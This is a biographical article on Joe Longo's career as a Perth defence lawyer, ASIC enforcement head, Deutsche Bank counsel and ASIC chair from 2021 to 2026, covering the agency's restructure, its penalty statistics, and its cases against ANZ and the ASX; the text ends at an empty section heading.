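# Joe Longo's career, from enforcement lawyer to chair of ASIC

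## Legal training and work before 2021

Joe Longo is an Australian lawyer who chaired the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the country's regulator of companies and financial conduct, from 1 June 2021 to 31 May 2026. As a young partner in a Perth law firm, he defended clients involved in the corporate collapses of the late 1980s. He then joined the regulator and ran its enforcement arm. Later, he spent 17 years as a senior lawyer at Deutsche Bank in Hong Kong and London.

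### What ASIC does

The agency began work in 1991 as the Australian Securities Commission (ASC), replacing an older national commission and the corporate affairs offices of the states and territories, according to ASIC's *What we do*. On 1 July 1998 it took on consumer protection in insurance, deposit taking and superannuation (Australia's compulsory retirement savings) and was renamed ASIC. In 2010 it also became responsible for consumer credit and for supervising trading on share and futures markets. A firm that gives financial advice, deals in financial products or lends to consumers generally needs an ASIC licence. As a licensee, it must meet duties such as providing its services efficiently, honestly and fairly.

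A separate agency, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), supervises the financial soundness of banks, insurers and superannuation funds. In June 1998, shortly before the agencies' responsibilities were divided this way, ASC chairman Alan Cameron gave a parliamentary committee a rule of thumb for the division. His agency would look after people "on the way in", as they put money into a fund or bank, and APRA would look after the health of the institution once the money was inside. In practice the agencies' responsibilities overlap, especially in superannuation.

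ASIC can take a suspected breach to court in two ways. In a civil penalty case, it sues in its own name, must prove its case on the balance of probabilities, and asks the judge to order the company or person to pay a penalty, which doesn't carry a criminal conviction. In a criminal case, ASIC investigates and passes its evidence to the Commonwealth Director of Public Prosecutions, who decides whether to lay charges and runs all but minor prosecutions. The prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and a convicted person may go to prison.

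### Perth, New York and the Bond Group

Longo earned two honours degrees from the University of Western Australia, a Bachelor of Jurisprudence and a Bachelor of Laws, and a Master of Laws from Yale, according to a career summary by ASIC (2025). He started as a corporate lawyer at the Perth firm Parker & Parker and worked in New York from about 1986, according to *Joe Longo*, a profile in the Western Australian publication Business News. The fullest chronology of these early years is in *New ASIC chief Frydenberg's white collar defender*, a September 2021 attack on his appointment by the Citizens Party, a minor party. It describes his New York work as commercial and corporate finance law.

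Longo returned to Perth in 1988, in his late twenties, to become a partner at Parker & Parker. The Bond Group then collapsed, and its founder, Alan Bond, went bankrupt with personal debts that The Independent put at about A$500 million. The newspaper also estimated that taxpayers lost A$1 billion on "WA Inc", a series of deals between the state government and Perth businessmen in the 1980s. A royal commission followed, and Parker & Parker was Bond's main legal representative. In 1992 Longo told the *Australian Financial Review* that the firm had a "sizeable team" of solicitors on Bond Corporation work, according to a passage reproduced on the politician Gerard Rennick's website.

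Longo described this period to a business audience in Perth in June 2025, in an interview that ASIC published as a transcript. He said he worked in the firm's litigation section and for a long time did "what we now call white-collar defence work". He worked closely with Bond for a time, partly on the royal commission. He also did "a couple" of something else for Bond, but the noun is inaudible on the recording. He said Bond "was acquitted after the second one". The complexity of the cases attracted him, as did the senior practitioners who came from all over the country to work on them. He recalled that lawyers had practised either corporate or criminal law until then, but that the two fields merged from the late 1980s.

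In those years he also argued publicly against the ASC, which he would later join, over "derivative use immunity". The ASC could compel people to answer questions even when the answers incriminated them, but this immunity stopped prosecutors from using evidence found by following up those answers. The ASC wanted the immunity abolished. Longo told a conference in 1992 that its removal would take away the right not to incriminate oneself, and in a paper that December he called for its return, according to the Citizens Party. He conceded in the same paper that the ASC's lawyers said the immunity had caused them "profound" difficulties. He thought the growth of the regulator's powers was an over-reaction to the 1980s, and he argued that most suspects were middle-class people with little means of resisting an investigation. In 1994 he told a parliamentary inquiry that it was "unreal" and "unworkable"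 to ascribe a "corporate culture" to a company in order to hold it criminally liable.

All this is roughly what one would expect from a defence lawyer with clients under compulsory examination, and the self-incrimination point is serious regardless of who makes it. The party, however, takes it as proof of an ideological dislike of regulation. It does show that he made a large change of position, at least on paper, when he joined the ASC's Perth office as a litigation consultant in February 1995.

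The move raised a conflict of interest, since the ASC was investigating Bond's companies. Members of the federal parliament asked about it, and the ASC said Longo would have no part in those matters. Bond pleaded guilty in 1997, after a four-year investigation by 22 ASC staff. By then Longo was running enforcement for the whole agency, but no source mentions him having a role in the case.

When asked in 2025 what it took to go from the defence side to the investigating side, Longo replied, "Not much of a process." He attributed the move to curiosity and an ambition to do different things, called himself a bit of a risk taker, and said he had been encouraging ASIC's young lawyers to try both private and public work. He acknowledged that plenty of people succeed by staying in one sector, but thought it was in the public interest for regulators to attract people with varied backgrounds. That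 is a reasonable case for movement in general, though the handling of former clients still depends on the agency's arrangements.

### Running enforcement

Longo became the ASC's national director of enforcement and moved to Sydney in September 1996, according to the Citizens Party. The agency became ASIC while he was in the post. Sources disagree about when he left. ASIC (2021) gave his years in the post as 1996 to 2000, but the agency's 2025 summary gives 1996 to 2001. He was still in the job on 30 March 2000, when he appeared as a witness in the Parliament of Australia's *Statutory oversight of the Australian Securities and Investment Commission* (2000). The witness list in the Parliament of Australia's *Statutory oversight of the Australian Securities and Investments Commission* (2001) shows that Peter Wood headed enforcement by 14 June 2001. The later date has better support because Longo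 himself says 2001 and the University of Melbourne's *Joseph Longo* credits him with five years in the post, but a departure at the very end of 2000 would fit almost as well.

Longo's job was to direct all of the agency's investigations and litigation, which involved several hundred people around the country. ASIC as a whole had 1,225 full-time equivalent staff in 1998–99, according to its annual report for that year. Longo recalled that he arrived with a lawyer's disdain for the media, but a colleague told him that he would take media training and return her phone calls. He later gave regular print and television interviews.

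He also had to answer to parliament, and a hearing on 4 June 1998 shows him doing so at length. The subject was Giant Resources, a company that had gone into liquidation in 1990 with losses of up to $300 million. A Labor senator, Stephen Conroy, wanted to know why the ASC had never opened a criminal investigation into its directors, one of whom had since become a High Court judge. The Parliament of Australia's *Australian Securities Commission Annual Report 1996-97* (1998) records the agency's reasons:

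- Major parties had already fought out the issues in civil litigation.
- Those parties had the money to look after themselves.
- The conduct dated from 1988 and 1989.
- The available evidence did not show that the directors had acted against the company's interests.
- The liquidator, who winds up a failed company and must report misconduct to the regulator, thought no further action appropriate.

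Kelvin Thomson, another Labor member, objected to the first two. He said the interests of the people suing and the interests of the public "may well be entirely different", and the ASC's duty was to the public. Longo answered that the creditors were banks rather than "mums and dads", and that the case for the regulator to step in was stronger where victims could not afford to sue. This explains how an agency short of money chooses its cases, but it does not really answer Thomson's point, because crimes against banks are also crimes. Longo was more convincing when he said that officers had weighed the position of every director, that the judge who had been a director had paid nothing towards any settlement, and that there was too little material to justify an investigation. He added that liquidators usually complained that the ASC prosecuted too seldom, and this one had not. A civil suit also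 did not rule out a criminal case, since the ASC often went to court quickly to freeze assets and brought criminal action later.

The decision he was defending dated from 4 April 1996, some five months before his promotion.

At the hearing in March 2000, Conroy raised ASIC's investigation of National Textiles, an insolvent company. The prime minister had referred to the investigation in public, and Conroy, who saw a potential conflict of interest, asked what criteria governed telling ministers about investigations. Longo said there were none. He said ministers were entitled to briefings about all of ASIC's functions, including investigations, and that the agency gave them on an "as needs" basis under its act. Cameron was more guarded and said ASIC might keep an investigation secret even from a minister if disclosure would damage it. Because ASIC decided what was appropriate in the circumstances,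 outsiders had little way to check who was told first, which was Conroy's concern.

A speech from the same years shows how he thought about new technology. Longo (1998), in *Cyber enforcement in the financial services sector*, told a Sydney conference that the kinds of misconduct on the internet "have not changed, only the medium has changed", and that existing law mostly covered them. His examples were concrete:

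- A website called The Chimes offered to buy the share entitlements of policyholders in AMP, a large insurer about to list on the stock exchange, at a fixed price before the float. Neither the site nor its owner had a securities dealer's licence, and ASIC made an urgent application to the Federal Court to have the offer taken down.
- In Victoria someone posted news of a "monster oil find" that would send a company's shares up. The company denied it and ASIC had the page removed.
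- Two 15-year-olds in Sydney were running an internet provider from a garage. They had attracted 380 customers in just over three months with heavily discounted 12-month contracts before ASIC intervened to have an administrator appointed.

Longo acknowledged that ASIC could act only against people it could identify and locate, and he called the cases where it could overcome problems of identity, evidence and proof "unfortunately few". ASIC had begun a two-year project to monitor newsgroups and bulletin boards and to find out how much of the monitoring could be automated.

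One case in the speech ended in an enforceable undertaking, a promise that a firm negotiates with the regulator and that a court can enforce. Greenscape International, a Melbourne company, undertook to take a public fundraising scheme off the internet and not to promote similar ones. Longo said in the speech that ASIC had had the power to accept undertakings since 1 July 1998, so the tool came from legislation and he was the enforcement head who first used it. *Not your average Joe*, an early 2022 profile from the Australian Institute of Company Directors, slightly overstates his role by crediting him with introducing undertakings at ASIC. Firms can give an undertaking without admitting wrongdoing, which makes the process quick but also led the royal commissioner Kenneth Hayne to doubt in 2019 that undertakings deterred anyone.

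The press was critical of enforcement in these years. The Citizens Party collects headlines such as "ASC verdict: this watchdog lacks bite" (1998) and quotes at length from Adele Ferguson's September 2000 article in the *Australian Financial Review*, "The watchdog no one fears". Ferguson reported that ASIC received 7,904 complaints in 1998–99 and investigated 233 of them, about 3 per cent. An insolvency specialist told her that he kept sending in files on corporate fraud and nothing happened. Longo argued that ASIC should pick cases for their "regulatory impact", and that there was no point in investigating one that did not matter.

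The party selected these reports to make a case against him, and the ratio alone proves little. David Knott, who followed Cameron as chairman, told parliament in June 2001 that ASIC could investigate only a very small share of complaints and typically had just under 200 active investigations in any year. ASIC was also short of money and had warned in its own report that it might have too few staff. One complaint is harder to explain away. A Perth pensioner lost his life savings to a serial fraudster, and ASIC had been receiving complaints about the fraudster since 1993. Longo called the matter "regrettable" and said that ASIC had issued a public warning about the scheme. According to the party, the *Sydney Morning Herald* reported in December 2000 that this was untrue.

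### Deutsche Bank and the return to Perth

After leaving ASIC, Longo returned to private practice as a senior counsel in the Sydney office of Freehills, which his old firm had by then become part of. He joined Deutsche Bank in 2002 and was general counsel (head of legal) first for Asia-Pacific and then for the United Kingdom, Europe, the Middle East and Africa. He spent 17 years at the bank in total. Official summaries say he was general counsel in London and Hong Kong for that whole period, but Business News describes the two posts as among several senior roles. According to the AICD profile, he also chaired the bank's reputational risk committee and dealt with investigations that ran across several countries.

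Deutsche Bank paid very large fines for misconduct during that period. Critics brought this up when Longo became chair of ASIC, but none of them tied him to a particular decision. John Hempton, a former Treasury official, called the bank's conduct a "cesspit" in the *Australian Financial Review*, but said he knew nothing about Longo, who might have been trying to clean up the bank from inside. He complained that nobody had made that case. Nicola Wakefield Evans, a company director and former law firm partner who worked extensively with Longo while he was at the bank, thought his first-hand dealings with foreign regulators would be an asset to ASIC. There is little else on the public record about what he did at the bank.

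Longo says he learned that the law was seldom the hardest part of a problem. The bank had good lawyers, both in-house and external. The harder parts were uncertainty, emotion, culture and people's defensiveness about whether they had done wrong. A problem in Japan needed different handling from a very similar one in India or South Korea. Thirty years earlier, he had told a parliamentary inquiry that corporate culture was an unworkable idea. He was talking about criminal liability then, so the two views are compatible, but by 2025 culture was one of his main explanations for things going wrong in a company.

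He resigned from the bank in March 2019, and by July he was a senior adviser in the Perth office of Herbert Smith Freehills, successor to the firm where he had been a partner in 1988. Simpkins (2019), in *Former ASIC director becomes legal regulation adviser*, reported that he would advise clients in Australia, Asia and the UK on how global banks handle regulators, investigations and non-financial risk. Non-financial risk means losses from misconduct or failed systems rather than bad loans or market moves. The firm's Luke Hastings linked the hire to growing regulatory pressure on Australian financial institutions. Longo also sat on the advisory committee for the Australian Law Reform Commission's review of corporate criminal responsibility, whose report reached parliament in August 2020. He was still an adviser at the firm when the government chose him to chair ASIC in 2021.

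## Appointment as chair and the reorganisation of ASIC

### The vacancy

Longo's predecessor as chair, James Shipton, left after a dispute over a bill for tax advice. The government had agreed to pay for some advice when Shipton moved to Australia to take the job in early 2018. The first estimate was $9,000, according to Money Management's *How Shipton's $9,000 tax advice bill grew six figures*. By September 2018 the accounting firm KPMG expected to charge $60,000 to $70,000, and ASIC agreed to cover $9,500. A month later ASIC told Shipton it would cover the full cost. Accountants Daily's *ASIC paid KPMG $118k for chair's personal tax affairs* reports that the advice cost $118,557 in total and that ASIC also incurred $78,266 in fringe benefits tax.

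The Auditor-General, Grant Hehir, raised the matter with Treasurer Josh Frydenberg on 22 October 2020. Hehir thought the payments might have exceeded the limits set by the Remuneration Tribunal, which decides senior officials' pay, and found that ASIC had not always followed procurement rules. He had similar doubts about the $750 a week that ASIC had paid for deputy chair Daniel Crennan's accommodation. He told a parliamentary committee that a tax bill close to the first estimate would have been within the limits. The next day, Frydenberg announced an independent review in the Australian Treasury's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission* (2020). Shipton took leave without pay and repaid the money. Crennan, who had already planned to leave, resigned on 26 October.

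In *Abridged report on the review of ASIC governance arrangements*, Thom (2021) found that the government's agreement could not have covered unlimited costs. She put a reasonable bill for the tax returns at up to about $11,750. She also described ASIC as slow. Auditors had questioned Crennan's payments in August 2019, and ASIC took 13 months to decide not to ask the tribunal for a ruling.

Thom made no adverse finding against Shipton but said Treasury could reasonably seek legal advice on whether he had breached codes of conduct. Press accounts such as Buckley's *Government appoints new ASIC chair*, however, say that her review cleared him. After considering her report and further legal advice, Frydenberg announced in the Australian Treasury's *Outcomes of review of ASIC Governance* (2021) that there had been no misconduct and no breach. He and Shipton nevertheless agreed that it was in ASIC's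 best interests for Shipton to go. Shipton returned to work on 1 February 2021 and stayed until the end of May.

### The choice of Longo

On 29 April 2021, Frydenberg announced Longo's appointment for five years from 1 June. The Australian Treasury's *Appointment of new Chairperson and Deputy Chairperson* (2021) named Sarah Court as a deputy chair for the same term, replacing Crennan. Court had been a commissioner of the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission since 2008 and led its enforcement work.

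A reporter asked Frydenberg that day why Longo was the best candidate, and whether deputy chair Karen Chester would stay, "because she was an applicant". Chester had been acting chair during Shipton's leave. Frydenberg did not dispute that she had applied, and said he had spoken to her before the announcement. In the Australian Treasury's *Doorstop interview, Parliament House, Canberra* (2021), he said Longo had "the right mix of experience" because he had been a lawyer, had worked in banking and knew ASIC from running its enforcement arm. He did not compare the candidates. He also called Longo "a level-headed, calm, considered professional" and agreed that the regulator had been through a turbulent period. Chester was still a deputy chair under Longo in mid-2023.

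### The government's instructions

In 2019, Hayne's royal commission into misconduct in banking recommended a new body to oversee the regulators. Parliament created the Financial Regulator Assessment Authority (FRAA) in 2021, around the time of the appointments, to assess ASIC and APRA every two years. According to the FRAA's *Effectiveness and Capability Review of the Australian Securities and Investments Commission* (2022), the authority has three part-time members and a secretariat of Treasury staff, and it may not report on a single case alone. Frydenberg wanted its first review to help the incoming chair keep ASIC effective and in line with the government's expectations.

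The government set out those expectations in a Statement of Expectations, the document in which a government tells an independent agency what it wants. Frydenberg released it on 26 August 2021, and ASIC replied the same day with a Statement of Intent. Both are in ASIC's *Statements of expectations and intent*. The government asked ASIC to support recovery from the COVID pandemic, keep down the costs of regulation, and consult Treasury when using its powers to modify rules. It also asked that ASIC's guidance not set higher standards than the law.

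The 2018 version had also asked for less red tape, so the 2021 version changed the emphasis. It also dropped the 2018 instruction that ASIC put "a substantial proportion of its resources" into surveillance and enforcement. Banking Day had anticipated the change in April, when it linked the promised statement to Frydenberg's view that regulators' role was to deliver on parliament's intent, "not to supplement, circumvent or frustrate it", and to his complaint that ASIC applied responsible lending rules too prescriptively.

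Lawyers and journalists read the documents mainly for what they implied about lawsuits. After Hayne criticised ASIC for avoiding the courts, the agency had adopted a policy of asking "Why not litigate?", under which staff who found a breach needed a reason not to sue. Norton Rose Fulbright noted that ASIC had reinforced the policy as recently as August 2020. Longo began to back away from it at a hearing on 18 June 2021. *ASIC pumps the brakes on 'why not litigate'* (Kendell, 2021) quotes him as saying that "no mantra is ever going to capture the subtlety" of enforcement. He said some matters would not justify the risk and cost of a court case, and ASIC might occasionally return to enforceable undertakings, the tool he had used in the 1990s. Labor senator Deborah O'Neill objected that ASIC had already fallen short of community expectations by passing up court cases because of cost. Longo gave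 an assurance that ASIC intended "to be an active litigant", according to *ASIC probed on 'why not litigate' future* (Goh, 2021).

When the statements appeared in August, Kendell (2021), in *New ASIC mandate to cut red tape*, wrote that ASIC had "officially jettisoned" its hard line. The law firm Clayton Utz's *ASIC's new Corporate Plan* likewise described a regulator dropping its mantra to suit the government's focus on recovery. Ashurst's *The Evolution of ASIC's Enforcement Approach* expected ASIC to keep litigating actively but choose its cases more carefully. This was the better reading, because the government's statement set no limit on how often ASIC could sue and told it to act independently in enforcement. ASIC did give up its presumption in favour of going to court. By mid-2023, according to Clifford Chance's *More bite required* (2023), Longo was complaining that ASIC took too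 little risk when deciding whether to sue, and said that its job was not to run "safe" cases.

The statement also made the chair solely responsible for managing ASIC. The commission (the chair, deputy chairs and other commissioners together) was to act as a non-executive body, like a company board. Previously, commissioners had run parts of the agency themselves. A Senate committee had complained in 2014 that this divided ASIC into silos and left commissioners assessing their own decisions. A 2015 review, which Chester co-wrote before joining ASIC, cited evidence that commissioners spent 58 to 77 per cent of their time on operations and administration. ASIC disputed this, saying that they had spent about 59 per cent of their time on strategic matters over a sample month. The review recommended a full-time non-executive commission with a separate head of office to run the agency, so Longo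 had to implement a model that was partly the work of Chester, whom he had beaten to the job of chair.

### The reorganisation

Longo used his first appearances in parliament mostly to ask for time. In *Senate Economics Legislation Committee*, an opening statement from his second day in the post, Longo (2021) spoke of "a turbulent few years" and said he would spend his first months talking to staff and outsiders before setting a strategy. He also volunteered that ASIC would pay the reasonable costs of his move from Perth to Melbourne, which was sensible after what had happened to Shipton.

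On 18 June he told ASIC's parliamentary oversight committee that he had started to examine the agency's operating model and structure, including its information technology, finance and compliance. Longo (2021), in *Parliamentary Joint Committee on Corporations and Financial Services*, also defended ASIC's handling of the share prospectus of the software company Nuix. ASIC had received three letters of complaint about the prospectus in November 2020. Longo said staff had questioned the company and found no apparent material omission. He also said ASIC checked a prospectus for disclosure and did not judge the merits of the offer.

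Some of the new management structure was in place before Longo took over, as ASIC had already begun to separate its commissioners from management. It had created a head of office and a layer of executive directors in 2019, and the head of office became a chief operating officer in 2021. Warren Day already held that title when he appeared at the hearing on 2 June.

The FRAA found in July 2022 that ASIC was "generally effective and capable in the areas reviewed". The review covered strategic planning, surveillance and licensing, but not enforcement, for which ASIC had been criticised most. The Australian Treasury's *Effectiveness and capability review of ASIC* (2022) and ASIC both omitted the word "generally" when they welcomed the report on 25 August. The FRAA recommended that ASIC improve its data and technology, its dealings with outsiders and its measurement of results, and broaden its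 mix of staff skills. It did not assess the governance structure, but it recorded that some staff found the division between commissioners and executives unclear. Longo (2026), in *Parliamentary Joint Committee on Corporations and Financial Services, Opening Statement*, quoted the finding while arguing that ASIC had grown stronger. The finding is weak support for that claim because the review came before the main restructure.

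A week before ASIC welcomed the report, Longo damaged his standing with the staff he was trying to reorganise. Aaron Patrick wrote in *ASIC corporate cop Joe Longo waged legal warfare against business* that Longo lost his temper with subordinates at a meeting about prosecutions, and that someone leaked the resulting complaint to the press. In *Heavily redacted letter details Longo misstep*, Taylor (2023) cites a Treasury letter that dates the incident to 18 August 2022, but the redacted version does not show what he did. Court took the matter to Treasury because she and other senior officers thought ASIC would have a conflict of interest in investigating its own accountable head.

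The Treasury official found no dispute about the facts and judged the handling "adequate in the circumstances". Longo accepted that his approach had been wrong. He apologised to the officers in person, and then to the whole enforcement committee on 25 August, with about 150 staff on the call. Patrick found no further public concerns about his behaviour.

By early 2023 an internal review had produced a draft structure. ASIC described the plan in a statement to the Senate's supplementary estimates hearings, at which its officials appeared on 16 February. The recurring complaints were slow decisions, poor coordination, resources that did not match priorities, and the agency's handling of risk. The plan grouped regulatory work into four areas: intelligence and technology, regulation and supervision, enforcement and compliance, and markets. Its authors wanted information about individual matters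 to reach enforcement teams faster. The changes then came in stages:

- Early May 2023: Longo announced the structure to staff. Tim Mullaly, who had been at ASIC for more than two decades, would lead the separate financial services and markets enforcement teams as one group. Greg Yanco, the head of markets, would run an enlarged regulation and supervision division. Government Career's *ASIC shakeup looms* reported that the aim was a less siloed approach to enforcement.
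- 1 July 2023: The structure took effect and Day's title changed to chief executive officer. The chief executive runs operations and makes the non-regulatory decisions, which frees commissioners for strategy and outside contact.
- August 2023: ASIC (2023) named the next tier of leaders, including a chief investigator who would also lead small business enforcement. Calissa Aldridge took charge of markets "end-to-end", from supervision to enforcement.
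- February 2024: ASIC announced a registry and intelligence group, because responsibility for the national business registers was returning to it. It also formed a separate group for digital, data and technology.
- October 2024: Longo announced that Peter Soros would come from AUSTRAC, the financial intelligence agency, to run regulation and supervision, and that Chris Savundra, ASIC's general counsel, would take over enforcement. Financial Newswire's *ASIC makes new exec appointments, continues 'org redesign'* reported both moves.

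The merger of enforcement was less complete than the May announcement suggested. An organisation chart in ASIC's annual report for 2023–24 still shows a markets enforcement team under Aldridge, outside Mullaly's group. That may be sensible, since market cases need specialists, but it leaves two chains of command. The commission's "non-executive" role still included deciding significant cases, and the full commission met 43 times that year as an enforcement committee to do so.

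By June 2024, Longo and Court were the only commissioners left from June 2021. Sean Hughes left in February 2023, Danielle Press's term ended that September, and Chester's was due to end the following January. Alan Kirkland, Kate O'Rourke and Simone Constant joined after being appointed in 2023. Longo was only partly responsible for these changes, because the government nominates commissioners. Turnover among executives was also high. Day left in May 2024 for the Commonwealth Director of Public Prosecutions. Yanco succeeded him as chief executive, and Scott Gregson held the post by May 2026. Critics in parliament and industry doubted in 2023 that new reporting lines would fix slow enforcement, and unnamed insiders told the press that ASIC needed new talent. Longo conceded to a House of Representatives committee that the transformation "has seen some short-term impacts", according to Broker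 News' *ASIC chair reports progress to house committee*.

In a 2025 statement published by ASIC, Longo called the reorganisation the agency's "most significant organisational restructure in 15 years" and said he had known from the start that ASIC needed to become "a modern, confident and ambitious regulator". In 2022 the FRAA had recorded his aim as "ambitious, confident and digitally enabled". In his last statement to the oversight committee, in May 2026, he said modern meant giving priority to data and technology, confident meant acting decisively and in public, and ambitious meant being willing to test the law.

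Andrew Bragg, an opposition senator, had told Patrick some months earlier that ASIC's "structure and culture" were still broken and that it hardly mattered who ran it. Bragg cited the government's failure to respond to a parliamentary inquiry into victims of financial crime who had sought ASIC's help.

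## Enforcement, other priorities and departure

### The yearly priorities

In November 2022 ASIC began publishing a yearly list of the kinds of misconduct it intended to pursue. Court announced the first list at the agency's annual forum, and ASIC (2022) said this was the first time it had named specific enforcement priorities. The 2023 priorities included greenwashing (misleading environmental claims), predatory lending and investment scams. For 2024, ASIC (2023) kept greenwashing and added areas including used car finance, market operators and the mishandling of insurance claims.

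ASIC had dropped its "Why not litigate?" presumption the year before. Hilder and Doherty (2022), in *ASIC confirms 2023 enforcement priorities*, noted that Longo and Court both told the forum that court action was not always the best response. The list of enforcement priorities, which Court (2022) called a signal to the market in *ASIC's Annual Forum 2022*, showed firms where ASIC was most likely to sue.

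Financial hardship is an example of an ASIC priority that led to court cases. Borrowers who can't meet their repayments may ask a lender for different terms, and the lender must answer within a set time. ASIC made this a priority for 2024, published a critical report on lenders that May, then collected data on how they were changing. ASIC's *Annual Performance Statements* (2025) report three court actions over hardship. National Australia Bank and a subsidiary had to pay $15.5 million, and Westpac later had to pay $26 million.

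Longo (2026) gave three reasons for the practice in *The power of public accountability*: a publicly funded agency should show where its resources go, the announcement itself deters misconduct, and ASIC has to answer for whether it did what it promised. Court (2023) also argued in *ASIC Annual Forum 2023* that naming an area could improve compliance. That effect is hard to measure, because misconduct that a firm abandons leaves no record. The accountability is real but limited, since ASIC both writes the list and reports on its own success.

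### Investigations and penalties

At his last parliamentary hearing, on 29 May 2026, Longo said that ASIC had more than doubled its annual number of formal investigations and quadrupled the value of penalties. According to a footnote to his statement, investigations rose from 110 in 2020–21 to 252 in 2024–25, and penalties rose from $24.9 million in 2019–20 to $104.1 million in 2024–25. The two comparisons start in different years, and the choice of starting year greatly affects the size of the increases.

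| Financial year | Formal investigations begun | Civil penalties ordered | Criminal convictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | 134 | $24.9m | 30 |
| 2020–21 | 110 | $189.4m | 29 |
| 2021–22 | 107 | $229.9m | 33 |
| 2022–23 | 134 | $185.4m | 35 |
| 2023–24 | 168 | $90.8m | 18 |
| 2024–25 | 252 | $104.1m | 19 |
| 2025–26 | more than 250 | $830m | 25 |

Longo became chair in the last month of 2020–21. The footnote measures investigations from that year and penalties from 2019–20, in each case the base year that gives the bigger rise. ASIC recorded penalties of $189.4 million in 2020–21, and by 2024–25 they had fallen by 45 per cent. Measured from 2019–20, investigations rose by 88 per cent, which is a large increase but not a doubling.

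But 2020–21 was also an unusual year. Professional Planner's *ASIC details $160M in H2, 2020 penalties* (2021) reported that two cases brought in $132.5 million, about 70 per cent of what became the year's total. One was against National Australia Bank subsidiaries that charged fees without providing a service, and the other was against AGM Markets, a derivatives provider. ASIC reported $229.9 million in Longo's first full year, but much of the work behind it predated him. By June 2022, court cases arising from Hayne's royal commission had produced more than $138 million in penalties and fines, according to ifa's *ASIC raises over $138m in penalties from royal commission matters*.

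The delay between investigation and penalty makes any single year a poor measure of a chair. ASIC's *Annual Performance Statement* for 2023–24 reports that civil cases decided that year had taken an average of 46 months from the start of the investigation. Most of the penalties in Longo's early years therefore came from investigations ASIC had opened under his predecessor, and some investigations opened under Longo will lead to penalties under Court. Investigation numbers respond faster. They barely changed in Longo's first year and rose after the 2023 restructure, which ASIC credits with quicker decisions about which matters to take further.

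Longo's departure statement, published by ASIC in September 2025, cited a "20 per cent lift" in civil proceedings over five years. But ASIC's *Year in Review* for 2023–24 counts 32 new civil proceedings, and ASIC's *Year in Review* (2025) counts 38 for the following year. That is a rise of 19 per cent in one year, so the statement may give the wrong period for the figure. The number of defendants rose much faster, from 69 to 195. In 2025–26 ASIC filed 32 cases, the same number as in 2023–24.

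### The record year

Penalties reached about $484 million between July 2025 and 27 May 2026, four days before Longo left. ANZ, one of Australia's four largest banks, accounted for $250 million of that. ASIC (2026) later put the total for the full financial year at $830 million.

Most of the late increase came from one judgment in June, after Longo's departure. ASIC (2026) announced penalties of $300.2 million against Union Standard and two firms that had operated under its licence. They sold contracts for difference, which are leveraged bets on price movements, and customers of the two firms lost more than $83 million. ASIC had started the case in December 2020, before Longo became chair. Most of the penalties may go unpaid, because Union Standard collapsed in 2020. FX News Group's *Australia court* reported claims of $357 million against the company and only $8 million to distribute.

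Finance Magnates' *Contracts for a Third of the Bill* (2026) described the record as "mostly built on one case", which slightly overstates the share of a judgment that supplied 36 per cent of the total. ANZ and Union Standard together supplied about two-thirds, leaving roughly $280 million from other cases. The equivalent figure for 2020–21, without that year's two largest matters, is about $57 million. The amount from smaller cases therefore also rose substantially, at least in Longo's final year.

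Higher statutory maximums probably explain part of the rise in penalties. In 2023 a court ordered ANZ to pay $900,000 for breaching disclosure rules during a $2.5 billion share placement in 2015, when the maximum was $1 million. In 2026 Electro Optic Systems, a much smaller company, had to pay $4 million for disclosure breaches. A court could now impose a far larger penalty for similar conduct, regardless of how willing ASIC is to sue. The size of this effect is unclear because the cases also differ in seriousness and in the number of breaches.

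ASIC's new criminal cases fell from 53 in 2020–21 to 23 in 2023–24 and 18 in 2025–26, even as civil penalties grew. Convictions also fell, then partly recovered, although some of the earlier counts include a few cases in which the court recorded no conviction. Some sentences were heavy. Chris Marco received 14 years, the longest term to follow an ASIC investigation, for defrauding investors of more than $34 million. He has appealed. Longo told parliament that ASIC could not run more criminal cases, or run them faster, while the Director of Public Prosecutions' budget for assessing them stayed the same.

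### ANZ

The most serious of ASIC's four cases against ANZ concerned a $14 billion government bond sale on 19 April 2023. The bank was helping the Australian Office of Financial Management, which borrows for the government. The price of the new bonds depended partly on the price of 10-year bond futures, and ANZ had futures to sell as a hedge. It sold a large volume around the moment of pricing, when it could have sold them gradually through the day. This pushed the bond price down and so reduced what the government could raise. ANZ had not told its client how much it still had to sell, and it gave misleading answers when the client later asked what had happened. ASIC estimated the cost at up to $26 million. The bank had also overstated its bond trading to the government for nearly two years, and the government used that data to choose banks for future sales.

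The other three cases were about ordinary customers:

- ANZ failed to respond to 488 hardship requests, in some cases for more than two years, and sent some of these customers to debt collectors.
- It advertised savings rates that it did not always pay. In one episode, 26,917 customers missed about $480,000 in interest.
- It charged fees to thousands of customers who had died and did not refund them.

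ANZ admitted the misconduct in September 2025 and joined ASIC in asking the Federal Court for penalties of $240 million. ASIC's *Federal Court orders $250 million combined penalties against ANZ* (2025) reports that Justice Jonathan Beach added $10 million on 19 December for the false trading data. He found "no redeeming feature whatsoever" in that conduct. The total was the largest ASIC had secured against a single entity and included a record $80 million for unconscionable conduct in the bond deal.

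Longo presented ANZ as a repeat offender. At a press conference in September 2025, he said the regulator had acted against the bank 11 times in just over a decade (ASIC, 2025). Seven earlier court penalties, from 2017 to 2023, totalled about $76 million. They had evidently not been enough, which is a fair argument for a much larger penalty.

Yet the outcome was also negotiated. ANZ noted in a statement about the three retail cases that it had cooperated with the investigations and admitted the breaches. Under Longo, ASIC was willing to negotiate facts and penalties as long as the result went before a judge and was made public. The extra $10 million gives some support to that arrangement, since it was added because a judge thought part of the agreed penalty was too low.

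### The ASX

ASIC had supervised the ASX, the operator of Australia's main share market, through years of technical trouble, and used stronger measures as the problems continued. It imposed conditions on the ASX's licence in 2021–22 and two years later issued the company an infringement notice, which ASIC (2024) called the first to any market operator. A firm that pays such a notice does not admit wrongdoing.

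ASIC also sued the ASX, which had tried and failed to modernise its software for recording shareholdings. ASIC accused the company of lying about the project, according to Patrick. When Longo left, he named the ASX among the companies that ASIC was holding to account, but ASIC's list of penalties for the first half of 2026 includes none against the ASX.

Separately, ASIC set up an independent inquiry into the ASX. After the inquiry's interim report, the ASX agreed in December 2025 to make the boards of its clearing and settlement businesses more independent and to reset its technology program with clear milestones. It must also hold an extra $150 million in capital until it reaches those milestones and ASIC agrees to reduce the amount. In March 2026 Longo told parliament that the final report was due by the end of that month.

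The extra capital requirement suits the problem better than a fine alone would. The market depends on the ASX's systems, so ASIC needed the company to repair them, and the requirement gives the ASX a reason to finish the repairs. Longo is known for lawsuits, but in this case the supervisory measures produced the clearest commitments.

### Markets, simpler rules and superannuation

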